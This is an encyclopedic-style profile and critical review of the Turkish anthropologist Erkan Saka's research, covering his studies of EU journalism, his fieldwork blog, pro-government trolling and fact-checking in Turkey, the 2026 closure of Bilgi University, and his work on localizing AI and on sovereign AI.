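# Erkan Saka: anthropologist, media scholar and blogger

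## Education, fieldwork and career at Istanbul Bilgi University

Erkan Saka is a Turkish anthropologist and professor of media and journalism studies at the private Istanbul Bilgi University. He studies media and politics in Turkey. He began by studying newspaper editors and columnists in the 2000s, then moved on to social media, the subject of his 2019 book, and has recently taken up artificial intelligence. He has written a blog, Erkan's Field Diary, since June 2004.

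Saka came to media studies through anthropology, where evidence usually comes from long acquaintance with a fairly small number of people. This is good evidence of how those people work and explain themselves, but much weaker evidence of how common their behaviour is. He also tends to take part in what he studies, which gets him close to his subjects but sometimes makes his distance from them hard to judge.

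Saka took a BA (1998) and an MA (2001) in sociology at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, then a PhD in anthropology (2009) at Rice University in Houston. His *CV* dates his first post at Bilgi to 2004, so he taught communication students there for five years while working on his doctorate. He started as a teaching assistant and was an associate professor by 2019. He spent the autumn of 2018 as a research scholar in anthropology at the University of California, Irvine, and the following spring in science and technology studies at MIT. He later became a full professor. The Social Science Research Council's profile, *Erkan Saka*, lists him as a professor and as a visiting fellow in Munich in 2024–2025, in a research group on messaging apps, encryption and extreme speech.

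### Journalists and the European Union

For his doctoral ethnography, a study based on long, close observation of a group and conversation with its members, Saka studied senior Turkish journalists. These editors and columnists explained the European Union to the public while Turkey negotiated for membership. EU leaders had agreed in December 2004 to open talks. In *The EU process assemblage and senior Turkish journalists*, a paper for a 2010 anthropology conference, Saka called EU reporting during this period "the mother of all political coverage".

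Saka argued that these journalists were an elite in their own right, rather than spokesmen for owners, party leaders or generals, and that they helped to organise and sustain the republican order that goes back to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish state. His most interesting claim is that journalistic output as a whole leaned against the EU, even though individual journalists might personally favour membership. He attributed this to the journalists' embeddedness, meaning their surroundings more than their convictions.

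Vocabulary may be part of the explanation. Saka's *Journalistic metaphors in understanding Turkey-European Union relations* examines the metaphors journalists used after the December 2004 summit. Some were gendered, while others concerned hope, being modern, or movement through space (the talks were slow). Journalists also wrote often of "concession", mostly over Cyprus. A columnist who calls a compromise a concession partly takes a side, whatever his view of the EU. A book chapter followed in 2008, titled "Yol vs Kapı", Turkish for "road versus door".

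This is plausible, but supporting the claim about output as a whole would require counting the articles, noting which papers ran them and assessing how hostile they were. Interviews with editors can suggest why people who aren't hostile write hostile copy, but they can't establish how much of it there was.

In *Interview with Dr. Erkan SAKA on Media and Politics* (2010), Saka listed three publications connected with his doctorate, one on theory, one on method and one on findings (the chapter on metaphors), and said he would probably publish more. His book *Turkish Journalism and the EU Process* (2014) drew on the research and thesis writing he had done between 2004 and 2009. He acknowledged that the ownership of the Turkish media had changed since then, but held that journalists were still political actors and worked in much the same patterns.

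### Assemblage

The book's subtitle is *A Political Assemblage*. An assemblage is a set of different parts (people, institutions, tools, rules) that act together for a time without forming a fixed whole. Saka worked on the idea as a graduate student with George Marcus, an anthropologist known for his criticism of how ethnographers write.

In *Assemblage*, Marcus and Saka (2006) traced the term "assemblage" to the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In the strict version, an assemblage arises where two open systems meet, and it has properties that nobody could have predicted from either system alone. It eventually ends, but it has no set lifespan. Marcus and Saka then examined four works that had borrowed the word, including Paul Rabinow's research on science and a volume on globalisation by Aihwa Ong and Stephen Collier. As far as they knew, nobody who borrowed the term had kept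 to the strict version. Researchers wanted a way to describe something that has a structure but is still changing, and "assemblage" gave them one.

Saka lost a promising opening for fieldwork at one newspaper when it changed hands. Ownership can also affect coverage, along with other influences that an organisation chart would mostly miss. In a hypothetical case, an editor has to run a story about Cyprus and the accession talks. The reporter has a briefing from Brussels, the columnist has written about national sovereignty for twenty years, the owner has business with the government, and everyone uses the word "concession". The story comes out hostile although nobody ordered it to be. A year later, under a new owner, the same people might write something else.

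Marcus and Saka themselves thought "assemblage" worked only as an allusion, and warned that it becomes a "dead metaphor" when a researcher insists on it too literally. By 2010 Saka was writing about "the EU Process Assemblage", with capitals and a definite article, and using it to help explain what senior journalists did. For the term to explain this, he needed to specify which ties influenced their work, such as those to the owner, the chief editor or the readers, and what the journalists would have written without those ties. Otherwise "because of the assemblage" comes close to meaning "because of everything around them".

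### The blog as a fieldwork tool

Saka began Erkan's Field Diary on the advice of one of his professors. Saka (2008), in *Blogging as a research tool for ethnographic fieldwork*, recalled that he first used it to lament the difficulties of fieldwork and his failed attempts to make contacts. Then he added links to the news, and the blog became a chronicle of Turkey and the EU. Later he added football, music and literature, along with a new research interest he called cyberculture. He had set up the blog to help him study newspaper journalists, but through keeping it he began to study the internet. His academic writing also reflects this change. Saka (2012), in *Siber Medya Sonrası Kamusal Alan ve Gazetecilik Pratikleri* (roughly, "The public sphere and journalism after cyber-media"), used blogging and citizen journalism (reporting by people who are not professional journalists) as his two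 examples of how new media were affecting the press.

Anthropologists normally keep their field notes private and publish an analysis years after leaving the field, when events have moved on. Saka thought a blog could help with this. Blogging made him write regularly and pushed him to turn scraps of observation into something a stranger could follow. When he had no will left to interview anyone, he could still post the news.

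The blog also brought him readers. About ten days after he stopped posting in late summer 2004, a political scientist in Spain who had been relying on it for news of Turkey wrote to ask why. The two later met in Istanbul. Daily visits rose from 240 to about 1,200. A columnist showed the blog to his chief editor, who immediately asked for Saka's contact details, and at least two interviewees knew of it before Saka mentioned it. This kind of access matters when the people being studied are more powerful than the researcher and have no particular reason to meet him.

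Saka makes perhaps the best argument in the paper only in passing. Anyone can follow in the posts how his views on the Kurdish question changed over four years, sometimes radically, whereas readers of a finished monograph usually can't see such changes.

The risks were mostly political. Saka once summarised news about a former Greek prime minister's book on a crisis between Greece and Turkey over the islet of Kardak. Someone quoted the post in a discussion forum, and more nationalist readers began to arrive. He put a great deal of time into staying neutral on the Armenian genocide debate. An American neoconservative blogger implied that he was anti-American. Saka saw this exposure as accountability, since a doctoral student otherwise has to satisfy only his advisers.

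Mary Stevens, who had blogged through her own doctoral fieldwork in Paris, was the discussant when the Media Anthropology Network, a group of European anthropologists, debated the paper online in May 2008. In *Comments on Erkan Saka's paper*, Stevens (2008) admired the blog but strongly criticised the paper. She wrote that well over ninety per cent of it matched a text Saka had prepared for a 2006 conference, and that he had not told readers so. As a result, some of his dates and figures were two years old. In the transcript, the EASA Media Anthropology Network's *E-Seminar on Erkan Saka's working paper* (2008), Saka replied that he had never meant to hide the earlier version, and that the seminar was the paper's first real review because he had been unable to attend the conference. He conceded that he perhaps should have mentioned the earlier version.

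Stevens also raised two objections to the argument. Her informants in Paris had come to trust her partly because she did not write about them, so a researcher who publishes constantly may lose some of that trust. She also doubted that blogging makes analysis happen earlier. She argued that it makes the analysis public, but that a post need not differ in substance from a private memo. She seems right about the writing itself. Saka would have to answer that readers' responses improve the analysis. He says in general terms that they made him rethink, but he gives no example of a comment that changed a finding.

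His replies in the seminar also complicate his case. When the head columnist of *Hürriyet*, a leading daily, refused to see him, a professor who knew the columnist arranged the appointment, and Saka admitted that "offline networks still rule". Most of his regular readers, he said, were not Turkish speakers, so much of the feedback he prized came from outside the society he was describing. He had also grown more hostile to some mainstream newspapers since the murder of the Turkish-Armenian editor Hrant Dink in 2007, and he suspected that his politics irritated some informants, though none had been openly hostile to him. He was publicly criticising the kind of newspaper whose senior staff he was studying, and this could well have affected who talked to him and how freely.

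Stevens also noticed that Saka posted about three times a day but filed a post under "Anthropology" only about once a week. Saka answered that he presented himself as an anthropologist and that it mattered more to talk to other people about their own fields.

### Work outside the university

From 2011 to 2017, Saka presented and advised on *Sosyalkafa*, a BJK TV show about social media and new media culture. From 2012 he wrote columns for the online news sites T24 and P24. He also covered online Turkish politics for Global Voices, an international citizen media site. His subjects included a data set on attacks against an opposition party's campaign offices and the live-tweeted trial over the killing of a protester from the Gezi Park protests, which began over an Istanbul park in 2013 and spread across the country. At Bilgi, he helped run a training programme for citizen journalists.

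Between 2017 and 2019 Saka was a reviewer for the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses fact-checking organisations against a shared code of principles. His academic writing on citizen journalism and verification therefore concerns work that he has taught or judged himself.

### The closure and reopening of Bilgi in 2026

Saka had been at Bilgi for 22 years when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ordered it to close. The trouble started with the university's owner, Can Holding, a Turkish conglomerate that had bought Bilgi in 2019 for $90 million and was later accused of money laundering, tax evasion and involvement in organised crime. The state seized the university in September 2025 and put it under a government-controlled fund, as Times Higher Education reported in *Turkey reverses move to close university after student protests* (2026).

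Erdoğan's decree, dated 21 May 2026, appeared in the Official Gazette shortly after midnight on 22 May, during exams. It relied on a provision for closing universities whose teaching falls below the expected level. Bilgi had recently passed its accreditation checks, as Asaf (2026) noted in *Turkey's reversed university closure edict*. Students and staff protested on campus, some of them through the night, and riot police arrived with water cannon. Erdoğan repealed the decree on 25 May. Saka called the episode "our three-day ordeal" on his blog.

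He estimated that around 20,000 students, more than 900 academics and 600 other staff were affected. The Council of Higher Education, in *Istanbul Bilgi University to Continue Educational Activities Following Presidential Decision* (2026), gave official figures of 22,000 students and 1,100 academic and administrative staff, plus 1,000 part-time academics, interns and student workers.

The reason for the closure remains unclear. The council's president described the revocation as a legal procedure that the authorities had to carry out. Yaprak Gürsoy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics who once taught at Bilgi, told Asaf that the closure was "just a blatant mistake". The economist Mehmet Ugur suspected a fight between factions of the ruling party, though he had no concrete information. A mistake seems more likely, since the state already controlled the university. Yaman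 Akdeniz, a Bilgi law professor, also leans towards that explanation, but pointed out that such decisions are too opaque for anyone to confirm it.

In July, after the university had reopened, its state-appointed management dismissed the historian Bülent Bilmez after 21 years. Agos, in *Bilgi'de kayyım 21 yıllık akademisyen Prof. Bilmez'in işine son verdi* (2026), quoted him as saying that he was targeted for his research on Kurds, Alevis and other minorities. Admissions results later showed that 40 per cent of Bilgi's undergraduate places were unfilled, up from 30 per cent the year before, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Trustee-hit Bilgi University sees mass placement vacancies*. Saka's faculty, Communication, had the worst result, filling 175 of its 419 places.

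Saka was still at Bilgi in the autumn, with a revised reading list for his digital anthropology course. He had also been writing a series of blog posts on academic life. The first nine, written before the closure, attacked university bureaucracy, rankings and funding. Those he has written since defend the university, beginning with the time it gives people to work on a question for years. In September 2026 he announced that he had become a coordinator of the new Hekimbaşı Advanced Studies Center, which opened its seminar programme on 18 September with the neuroscientist Salvatore Maria Aglioti.

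## Research on social media and politics in Turkey

Saka's fullest account of the Turkish internet is *Social Media and Politics in Turkey* (2019), a 140-page book about how the opposition used the internet and how the government and its supporters responded. Its seven chapters are in roughly chronological order.

The book opens with a history of the internet in Turkey, then devotes a chapter to a 2011 march against government plans to filter it. About 20,000 people gathered in Taksim Square, near Gezi Park, under the slogan "İnternetime Dokunma" ("Don't touch my internet"). Saka called the march "the most significant event in Turkey's digital activism history". That is a large claim but a defensible one, because a dispute over the internet had drawn a big crowd into the street two years before the Gezi protests.

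Saka traces the rise of citizen journalism to this activism. During the Gezi protests, people used Twitter, WhatsApp and the short-video service Vine to find medical help, record police violence, argue about politics and pass on news. The fifth chapter follows the civic groups that emerged afterwards. The last two chapters deal with the first political trolls and with fake news, shifting the book's focus to the activists' opponents.

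### The "authoritarian turn"

The ruling AK Party came to power in 2002 as a centre-right party that favoured joining the European Union. Writers on Turkey often say that it later took an "authoritarian turn", which many of them date to the government's response to the Gezi protests of 2013. Saka argued that the phrase may mislead, because internet users in Turkey faced repressive measures and surveillance from the beginning. On this view, the Gezi activists had built their networks under pressure, which may be why the networks proved fairly resilient.

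The first half of this claim is well supported. A court blocked YouTube in 2008, and the block lasted more than two years. The filtering plan came soon afterwards. Control of the Turkish internet began before the Gezi protests, since 20,000 people had already marched against it by then.

But even if the controls began early, their pace could still have changed later. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on internet freedom, placed Turkey among the five countries with the steepest long-term declines, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks among world's worst for internet freedom* (2025). It also found that the authorities had intensified their controls over the previous 15 years. That period begins before Gezi, which supports Saka's account, but a steep decline also means that Turkey's internet was once freer.

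Other evidence points to a tightening after 2013. The International Press Institute, which monitored online campaigns against journalists in Turkey, found that the abuse worsened after the failed coup of July 2016. In *Networks of Political Trolling in Turkey after the Consolidation of Power*, Saka (2021) himself wrote of "strong and increasing signs of authoritarianism" since the early 2010s, which is hard to distinguish from an authoritarian turn. His argument usefully corrects nostalgia about the years before Gezi, but he says too little about how much worse things became.

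### Reception of the book

The published responses to Saka's book are nearly all praise. In an unsigned review that a bookseller reproduces, the reviewer called it "an impressive volume", recommended it to everyone from undergraduates to faculty, and made no criticisms. Four academics wrote endorsements, which Saka reprinted in his blog post *A piece of good news from me. My Book is Out*. One of them, George Marcus, Saka's co-author on assemblage, noted that Saka returns at the end to the older tradition of online journalism for ways to counter the trolls. Endorsements are advertising, so they count for little as reviews. A better sign of his standing may be The Cairo Review's *State, Media, and Political Messaging in Contemporary Turkey*, whose reviewer faulted a different book for ignoring the work of Saka and other scholars of Turkish media.

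Reviewers might have looked more closely at Saka's active part in the events he describes. The unsigned review mentions it and seems to count it in his favour. But someone who spends years among committed activists will probably meet more people who kept going than people who gave up, and this matters in a book that finds "glimmers of hope" in digital networks.

### Checking the news during Gezi

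Saka also studied how people checked information during the protests. He lists a Turkish book chapter on the subject from 2015 and a talk to American anthropologists in 2016. Checking mattered because censorship and polarisation in the traditional media had led many people to rely on Twitter for news, where rumours spread as easily as reports.

To check a report from the street, a fact-checker usually starts by finding out who posted it first and whether that person was there. If there is a picture, the fact-checker looks for older copies of it and compares the buildings, weather and clothing with the place and date in the caption. The fact-checker then looks for a second witness, preferably one with no stake in the story. Finally, the result has to reach the people who saw the original claim, which is often the hardest part.

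After the Gezi protests, Saka gave the story that protesters had drunk beer in a mosque as an example of disinformation. Hürriyet Daily News reported in June 2013 that the mosque's muezzin, who gives the call to prayer, had not seen anyone drink alcohol there. His account doesn't prove that nobody drank, but he was in a good position to know and had no obvious reason to protect the protesters.

Government supporters also used fact-checking against the opposition. In November 2015, after a special forces operation in the Kurdish town of Silvan, AKTrolls allegedly circulated false images of the town. Ordinary opponents of the operation who shared the images were then accused of spreading disinformation. In this tactic, which Saka thought might be peculiar to Turkey, an account that looks critical of the government plants a false story, opponents repeat it, and pro-government "fact-checkers"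 then debunk it as proof that the opposition lies.

### Who the AKTrolls were

AKTrolls, the social media accounts that attack critics of the AK Party, became visible during the Gezi protests. Many people assumed that the party ran them as an army, and Saka's studies reach two rather different conclusions about whether it did.

In *Online political trolling in the context of post-Gezi social media in Turkey*, Karatas and Saka (2017) combined online ethnography with an archive of media reports about trolling. They concluded that the party had adopted trolling as a strategy, and that politicians and mainstream media worked together to make it effective. Trolls branded critics as terrorists and traitors, especially after the 2016 coup attempt. Some targets censored themselves or left social media, and ordinary citizens without protection were the most vulnerable.

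In *Social Media in Turkey as a Space for Political Battles*, Saka (2018) drew on participant observation and in-depth interviews. He found that trolling was more decentralised and less institutionalised than people generally thought, with a larger public making many decisions ad hoc. He still thought that AKTrolls reduced criticism of the government, partly by monitoring its critics.

The two can be reconciled, because a party can welcome, reward and amplify attacks without having an office that assigns them. But the difference may also come from the sources. Press reports tend to cover episodes in which a politician or television channel is visibly involved, while interviews reach people who are willing to talk.

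Saka described his fieldwork in most detail in the 2021 chapter. Between June 2015 and December 2016 he talked to about thirty user-activists, online and in person. He also interviewed people who worked on political social media campaigns or called themselves AKTrolls. One of the trolls had made documentaries for state television. Another, according to AK Party circles, was a Twitter organiser for the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher and former ally whom the government blames for the coup attempt. Saka got some of his best access in the cafés around At Pazarı, a square in Istanbul's conservative Fatih district where Islamists close to the party gathered. He used mapping software to chart the connections between accounts.

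This is good evidence that there were volunteers and that many of them acted on their own initiative. It is much weaker evidence about a central operation, since a paid organiser would have good reason to call himself a volunteer. Saka summed up the earlier study both as finding "insufficient evidence" for a centralised troll army and as showing that the networks were decentralised, but the first conclusion is safer.

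The trolls' simplest method was to swarm a target with threats and insults, which people in Turkey call "social lynching". Pelin Batu, a historian with her own television show, announced in July 2016 that she would stop tweeting because of it. Trolls also published personal information about their targets. Saka found that trolls in Turkey mostly gathered this information with the help of the authorities, whereas users in other countries often pool what they can find. Hackers took over opponents' accounts and filled them with pictures of Erdoğan. In one case they released a comedian's private messages, and he was then arrested. A single interviewee told Saka that state institutions might have helped the hackers recover messages the comedian had deleted.

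Saka looked for the kind of targeted advertising that Russian trolls had used in the United States but found none. Automated accounts were common, but so was manual effort. A programmer told him that a single troll could have up to a hundred accounts.

### From watching critics to setting the agenda

For the 2021 chapter, Saka monitored a list of trolls for more than two years and analysed a selection of their tweets, mainly from late 2018 to the local elections of March 2019. By then, Turkey had moved to a presidential system that gave Erdoğan more power. The trolls had less need to intimidate the opposition, and Saka found that their work had changed.

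Most had stopped being anonymous, and some threatened to sue people who called them trolls. They spent more of their time on what Saka called a culture war, complaining about old Western films on public television, a yoga project in schools and women who stopped wearing headscarves. They also attacked people on their own side, including a respected Islamist columnist who had made some mild criticisms and two of Erdoğan's former allies, Abdullah Gül and Ahmet Davutoğlu. They were a moderating influence on one subject, refugees. They supported the government's policy of accepting Syrian refugees, and some debunked false stories about refugees.

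Of the troll groups Saka found, the Pelikan group most resembled a business. It had money and connections to the party leadership, and it worked closely with a media company owned by the Albayrak family, into which Erdoğan's daughter had married. The group took its name from an anonymous blog that attacked Davutoğlu shortly before Erdoğan forced him out as prime minister in 2016. Other trolls came to resent the group, and in the quarrels that followed, trolls often accused their rivals of being Gülenists. Saka concluded that trolls are unreliable even for an authoritarian government. Their feuds led to secrets leaking to the opposition, and one militant whose account he had followed from the start returned under a new account as a critic.

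Saka still described the scene as relatively decentralised, although it included Pelikan, a well-funded group with access to the leadership. Both can be true, but the larger Pelikan's share of the scene's influence, the less the number of independent volunteers matters.

The definition of a troll is also a problem. In this chapter Saka counted as trolls pro-government users who didn't hide their identities and whose dealings with the authorities amounted to a form of surveillance. Not all of them accepted the label. This definition covers newspaper columnists and a well-known cartoonist, but it also includes the link with the authorities, so that link can't be a finding of the study. In *Researching Political Trolls as Instruments of Political Conservatism in Turkey*, a chapter of historical and methodological reflections, Saka (2022) treats the trolls as a "discourse community", a group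 of people who share aims and ways of talking. That is perhaps a better fit, since a group can share a vocabulary without anyone being in command.

### Newspapers and the Gulf crisis

The trolls' growing confidence had much to do with the state of the press. Saka and three Bilgi colleagues took a very different approach to studying the press, using the kind of counting that his doctoral research on EU coverage had lacked.

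In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other states cut ties with Qatar. The Turkish government briefly tried to stay neutral, then sided with Qatar. For *News Coverage of the Gulf Crisis in the Turkish Mediascape* (2019), Furman, Saka and colleagues searched the websites of 22 newspapers for "Qatar crisis" or "Gulf crisis" and removed irrelevant results by hand. This left 2,910 articles from 5 June 2017 to 15 January 2018, although the abstract gives 2,968. They classified each newspaper by political affiliation, ownership and ideology, cut a list of more than 1,500 words and phrases to 591, and compared how the newspapers used them. They then used a statistical technique called correspondence analysis to map the newspapers, placing those with similar vocabularies close together.

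The newspapers fell into three groups. Mainstream, conservative and Islamist papers formed the largest, with about 71 per cent of the coverage. Kemalist papers, which are secular and nationalist, produced about 13 per cent and used distinct terms, such as "siege" for the embargo and "Esad" for the Syrian president's name. The larger group wrote "Esed", a spelling that signalled opposition to him.

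The third group, left-wing and independent papers, had only 31 exclusive terms. Several of these papers were online and had grown out of the Gezi protests. The low number slightly undercuts the hopes Saka placed in digital opposition media, at least on foreign policy.

Furman and colleagues concluded that the pro-government press had "manufactured consent" for the decision to back Qatar, meaning that it had built support for those in power without open coercion. They identified corporate-owned papers as the driving force because nine of them had published 1,419 articles, 49 per cent of the total.

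The similarity in vocabulary is convincing, but the claim about who led is less so. *Karar* published the most articles, 374, and the study classed it as "private", not corporate. Two of the nine corporate papers, *Hürriyet* and *Posta*, supplied 459 of the 1,419 articles, and the study classed them as neutral. Their coverage already resembled that of the pro-government papers, and a pro-government company bought both in 2018. The study didn't measure what readers thought, so the conclusion that opposition papers couldn't shift public opinion is only an inference from how much they published.

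In the Gulf study, corporate newspapers set the agenda, but in the later chapter on trolls, published in 2021, pro-government media "mostly follows trolls, not vice versa". One possible explanation is that the press weakened between 2017 and 2019, as Saka believed. Testing this would require comparing when trolls and newspapers first used a given phrase, which neither study did.

### The Turkish internet in 2026

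Freedom House's *Turkey* (2026) rated the country "Not Free" for internet freedom, with 31 points out of 100, the same as a year earlier. That was the lowest score in Europe, according to Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa'nın son sırasında* (2026). Turkey did worst on violations of users' rights, scoring 7 out of 40.

Saka's claim that trolls had become a lasting part of Turkish politics has held up well. Freedom House found that online troll networks were still amplifying pro-government disinformation in the year to May 2026, though this finding does not show how centralised the networks are.

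The evidence for Saka's hopes about digital networks is mixed. The authorities slowed social media during opposition demonstrations, which suggests they still take online organising seriously. The slowdown also means they can disrupt it for everyone at once.

Later events have given less support to his emphasis on surveillance by users. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued that authoritarian governments use social media to track and crush their opponents, and Saka thought Morozov paid too much attention to software and platforms and too little to people informing on one another. But much of the recent pressure has come through the platforms. In September 2026 alone, blocking orders targeted at least 1,270 accounts on X, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *HRW, other rights groups urge Turkey to end internet censorship* (2026). A law passed in April will require social media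 companies to check users' ages or face heavy fines and slower connections.

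## AI in his research, teaching and writing

Saka was writing about algorithms by 2018, and in 2020 he wrote an encyclopedia entry on gender-biased algorithms, but his main fieldwork in those years was still on political trolls. AI has since become what he calls his "new research field". In July 2024, he said he would study AI development and "its encounter with the local knowledge" (Saka, 2024, *After the EASA conference, ruminations about my research agenda*). He wanted to take part as well as observe, in settings from classrooms and corporate training to government offices and start-ups working on Turkish-language software.

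### Localizing AI

Saka described the chapter "Localizing the AI: an ethnography of balancing acts between the stakeholders in the periphery" as the first substantive publication in the new field. It appeared in the *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence*, an open-access volume of 33 chapters edited by Udupa and Hervik (2026). Localizing AI means adapting AI systems and data to a local language, institutions and needs. The periphery means countries like Turkey, which mostly use systems built by companies elsewhere.

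Udupa and Hervik placed the 14-page chapter in the part of the book on making and tweaking AI rather than the part on coloniality, bias and disinformation. This suits Saka's approach of starting with what people in Turkey are trying to do with AI. He had been working on the subject since at least 5 December 2023, when he and his colleague Suncem Koçer brought non-governmental organisations (NGOs), academics and technology specialists together for a closed meeting at Bilgi, as part of an AI literacy project funded by Google Türkiye. Saka recorded the discussion with everyone's consent and used the transcript to write *Sosyal Fayda için Yapay Zeka* (2024), or "AI for Social Good".

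Many of the NGOs already used AI for everyday work such as transcribing meetings and summarising documents, and some had gone further. After the February 2023 earthquake destroyed many roads, İhtiyaç Haritası ("Needs Map") built a WhatsApp chatbot that worked out routes for small vehicles carrying supplies from its depot. Another group, Hayata Destek, had a tool that tracked how many people were moving between provinces. It hoped AI could make its needs assessments 70 per cent easier, a figure not based on measurement.

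The participants lacked data. Çiğdem Arıcıgil Çilan of Istanbul University was developing an index of the city's sustainability with a doctoral student. They found no ready database, so they had to collect health figures from the provincial health directorate, crime figures from the police and environmental figures from the weather service. Some of the main variables had never been recorded. Onur Varol of Sabancı University said that researchers could find ready-made tools for analysing English but not Turkish. Çağrı Önar, from a technology collective for civil society, pointed out that NGOs had libraries of Turkish publications that could help fill the gap.

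Saka concluded that the participants cared more about building data than about bias in data, one of the main subjects of AI debates elsewhere. The finding is interesting partly because he had written about bias himself. He listed it first among the results in a conference abstract that July, *Negotiating local knowledge with the AI* (2024), where he attributed it to Turkey's "leading NGOs".

The evidence that data was scarce is good, because people described particular projects that had run into the problem, although two of the clearest accounts came from Çilan and Varol, who are academics and not NGO staff. The evidence that participants cared less about bias is weaker. The agenda was about using AI for social good, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, opened the meeting with a talk on what AI could do for charities and what it had funded. Some of those present might have hoped for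 a grant, and so may have left out worries they would raise elsewhere. Saka noted that several large concerns, including job losses, discrimination and privacy, didn't come up because of who was there and what the meeting was about.

A shortage of data can itself produce bias. A language model trained mostly on English will usually do worse in Turkish, as Önar told the meeting. More Turkish text should help, but its source matters. Varol's group had trained a Turkish model on social media posts, which is sensible for detecting hate speech. A general chatbot trained on the same posts would learn partly from the trolls Saka had spent years studying.

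One request at the meeting shows why NGOs might need to worry about bias sooner than they expected. The Turkish Entrepreneurship Foundation receives about 150,000 applications from young people each year and wanted an AI tool to analyse them. It asks applicants how many siblings they have, and its representative thought that birth order helped indicate entrepreneurial potential. If the foundation trained a tool on its past choices, the tool could turn that belief into a selection rule and apply it to every applicant, and adding more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem.

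This background helps explain the "balancing acts" in the chapter's title. In the 2024 abstract, Saka described NGOs that needed data from public bodies, which were often reluctant to release it. The NGOs also had to decide whether to keep their own data to compete with one another or share it for the common good. Technology companies could supply the tools, but they wanted to expand their market and stay in line with government policy, and Saka expected this to cause tension with civil society. He had already seen a small example in Önar's complaint that the companies' usage limits had got in the way when his collective needed to move quickly after the earthquake.

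Saka was willing to criticise large technology companies after taking part in a project that one of them had paid for. But in the 2024 report he summarised Google.org's talk at length and without criticism. A Bilgi journal accepted the report as a commentary the day after receiving it. The report is best read as a careful record of one meeting. To show what Turkish NGOs in general think about bias, he would need to ask them directly, without a funder present.

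### Sovereign AI

In early 2026 Saka turned from studying organisations that use AI to studying the people who build it. In *New Fieldwork begins!*, Saka (2026) announced that he would follow projects to develop Turkish large language models. He called it his first substantive fieldwork since his research on trolls and said he was still working on access. The first scene he published is from a workshop where a public scientific institution asked, "Why should we produce Turkish models?" One young developer wore a hoodie that read "Anatolian pars", after the Anatolian leopard.

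The government has answered the workshop's question partly in terms of independence. A state that pursues "sovereign AI" tries to control its own AI systems instead of relying on foreign ones, and Turkey's national AI strategy for 2021–2025 treated dependence on foreign technology companies as a problem. The government later offered grants of up to 50 million lira, about $1.26 million, for projects adapting Turkish language models to fields such as finance and health. The minister responsible, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said the grants would "strengthen our technological independence", according to Daily Sabah. A grant of that size is enough to adapt an existing model, but far too little to train one that could compete with the leading American or Chinese systems.

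Saka doubts that this kind of programme delivers the independence it promises. *Sovereign AI and the reproduction of algorithmic power*, which he presented to European anthropologists in Poznań on 23 July 2026, draws on policy documents, institutional discussions and fieldwork on the language model that TÜBİTAK, the state's scientific research council, is developing. Saka argued that a national model still depends on global supply chains, training data and computing infrastructure. Its builders also tend to adopt the assumptions of the companies they want to escape, above all the belief that social problems have technical solutions. He added that a state that expands AI in the name of the national interest may gain new means of surveillance and narrow what people can know.

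The point about dependence is the strongest. A Turkish team could own its model and still run it on imported chips. If the team adapts an openly released foreign model, its version also inherits whatever the original learned in training. But a ministry that runs a model on its own servers is less dependent, because it no longer has to send citizens' records to a company abroad and no foreign supplier can switch the model off overnight. Saka's argument would be more useful if he separated the kinds of control that a national model gives the state from those it doesn't.

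The claim about surveillance needs different evidence. The Turkish state watched and blocked internet users for years without a language model of its own, so owning one might not change much. Saka could check whether officials can read what people type into the TÜBİTAK model, what texts its developers leave out of the training data, and how it answers questions about the Kurds or the Armenian genocide. He also wrote of "generative frictions", moments when local people contest a sovereign AI project or push it towards more pluralist ends, but gave no example in the abstract. A case in which a developer argued for including Kurdish sources, and won or lost, would help show how much room people have to influence these projects.

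### How to study a closed system

An anthropologist who wants to study an AI system may have no access to its code, and might not understand it anyway. On 23 February 2026 Saka gave a talk on this problem at Özyeğin University in Istanbul, which he published as *Opening the AI Black Box*. He started from the anthropologist Nick Seaver's distinction between treating an algorithm as a finished object that enters a culture from outside and treating it as something that people keep making through what they do with it. Engineers, product managers, lawyers, regulators and users all change how the system behaves, and an ethnographer can study many of them without seeing any code.

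If the company won't let the researcher in, the researcher can still work from outside. In an algorithm audit, the researcher sends a system many inputs, varies them in a planned way and compares the results statistically. A good test case would be "Esad" and "Esed", the rival spellings that divided Turkish newspapers in the Gulf study. A researcher could put the same hundred questions to a chatbot in both spellings. If the answers differed consistently, the spelling would be affecting them. The audit couldn't show whether the cause was the training text or a later decision by the developers.

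The walkthrough method needs only one account. The researcher goes through an app screen by screen and notes what each one allows, makes difficult and selects by default. This shows what the designers want people to do, though users may do something else. To find out what users do, Saka recommended studying "folk theories", ordinary users' explanations of why a system behaves as it does. These theories are often wrong about the software but still affect how people use it.

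Researchers can also gather evidence by following something from place to place, an approach Saka takes from George Marcus. They might follow a data set from the people who label it, often for low pay, to the engineers who train a model on it and the office that buys the result. Embarrassing public failures are also useful, because engineers, managers and critics then have to explain publicly what they normally take for granted. Saka advised researchers to study who is involved and how they argue, instead of deciding who is right.

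The most experimental method he discussed is "synthetic ethnography", in which the researcher uses AI models as instruments for fieldwork. One version involves creating a deepfake of the ethnographer, which Saka acknowledged raises serious questions about deception and consent. He thought anthropologists using any of these methods need "interactional expertise", meaning enough technical knowledge to follow specialists and question them sensibly, even if they couldn't do the specialists' job.

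These tools are helpful, but Saka overstated the case when he called ethnographic methods "uniquely equipped" to explain AI systems. Audits are largely statistical, and computer scientists do many of them. Ethnography is better at explaining why a team chose one data set over another, or why an office trusts a tool that its staff know to be unreliable. The researcher needs access to the team or office for some time to learn this. Getting that access may be the harder problem for Saka's own project, since a state research council can be as closed as any company's code.

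### Teaching

Saka also brings these methods into his classes. *My Digital Anthropology Readings for the Fall 2026 Semester* (Saka, 2026) gives the revised reading list for his course, which is open to outside listeners. He said that ethnographic approaches to AI take "a central role". Judging by their titles, 12 of the 26 required readings in the first seven weeks are about AI. The course opens with older work on fieldwork and the internet, then turns to digital methods, writing with generative AI, virtual worlds, algorithms and platform labour. The eighth week covers infrastructure and energy and includes Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*.

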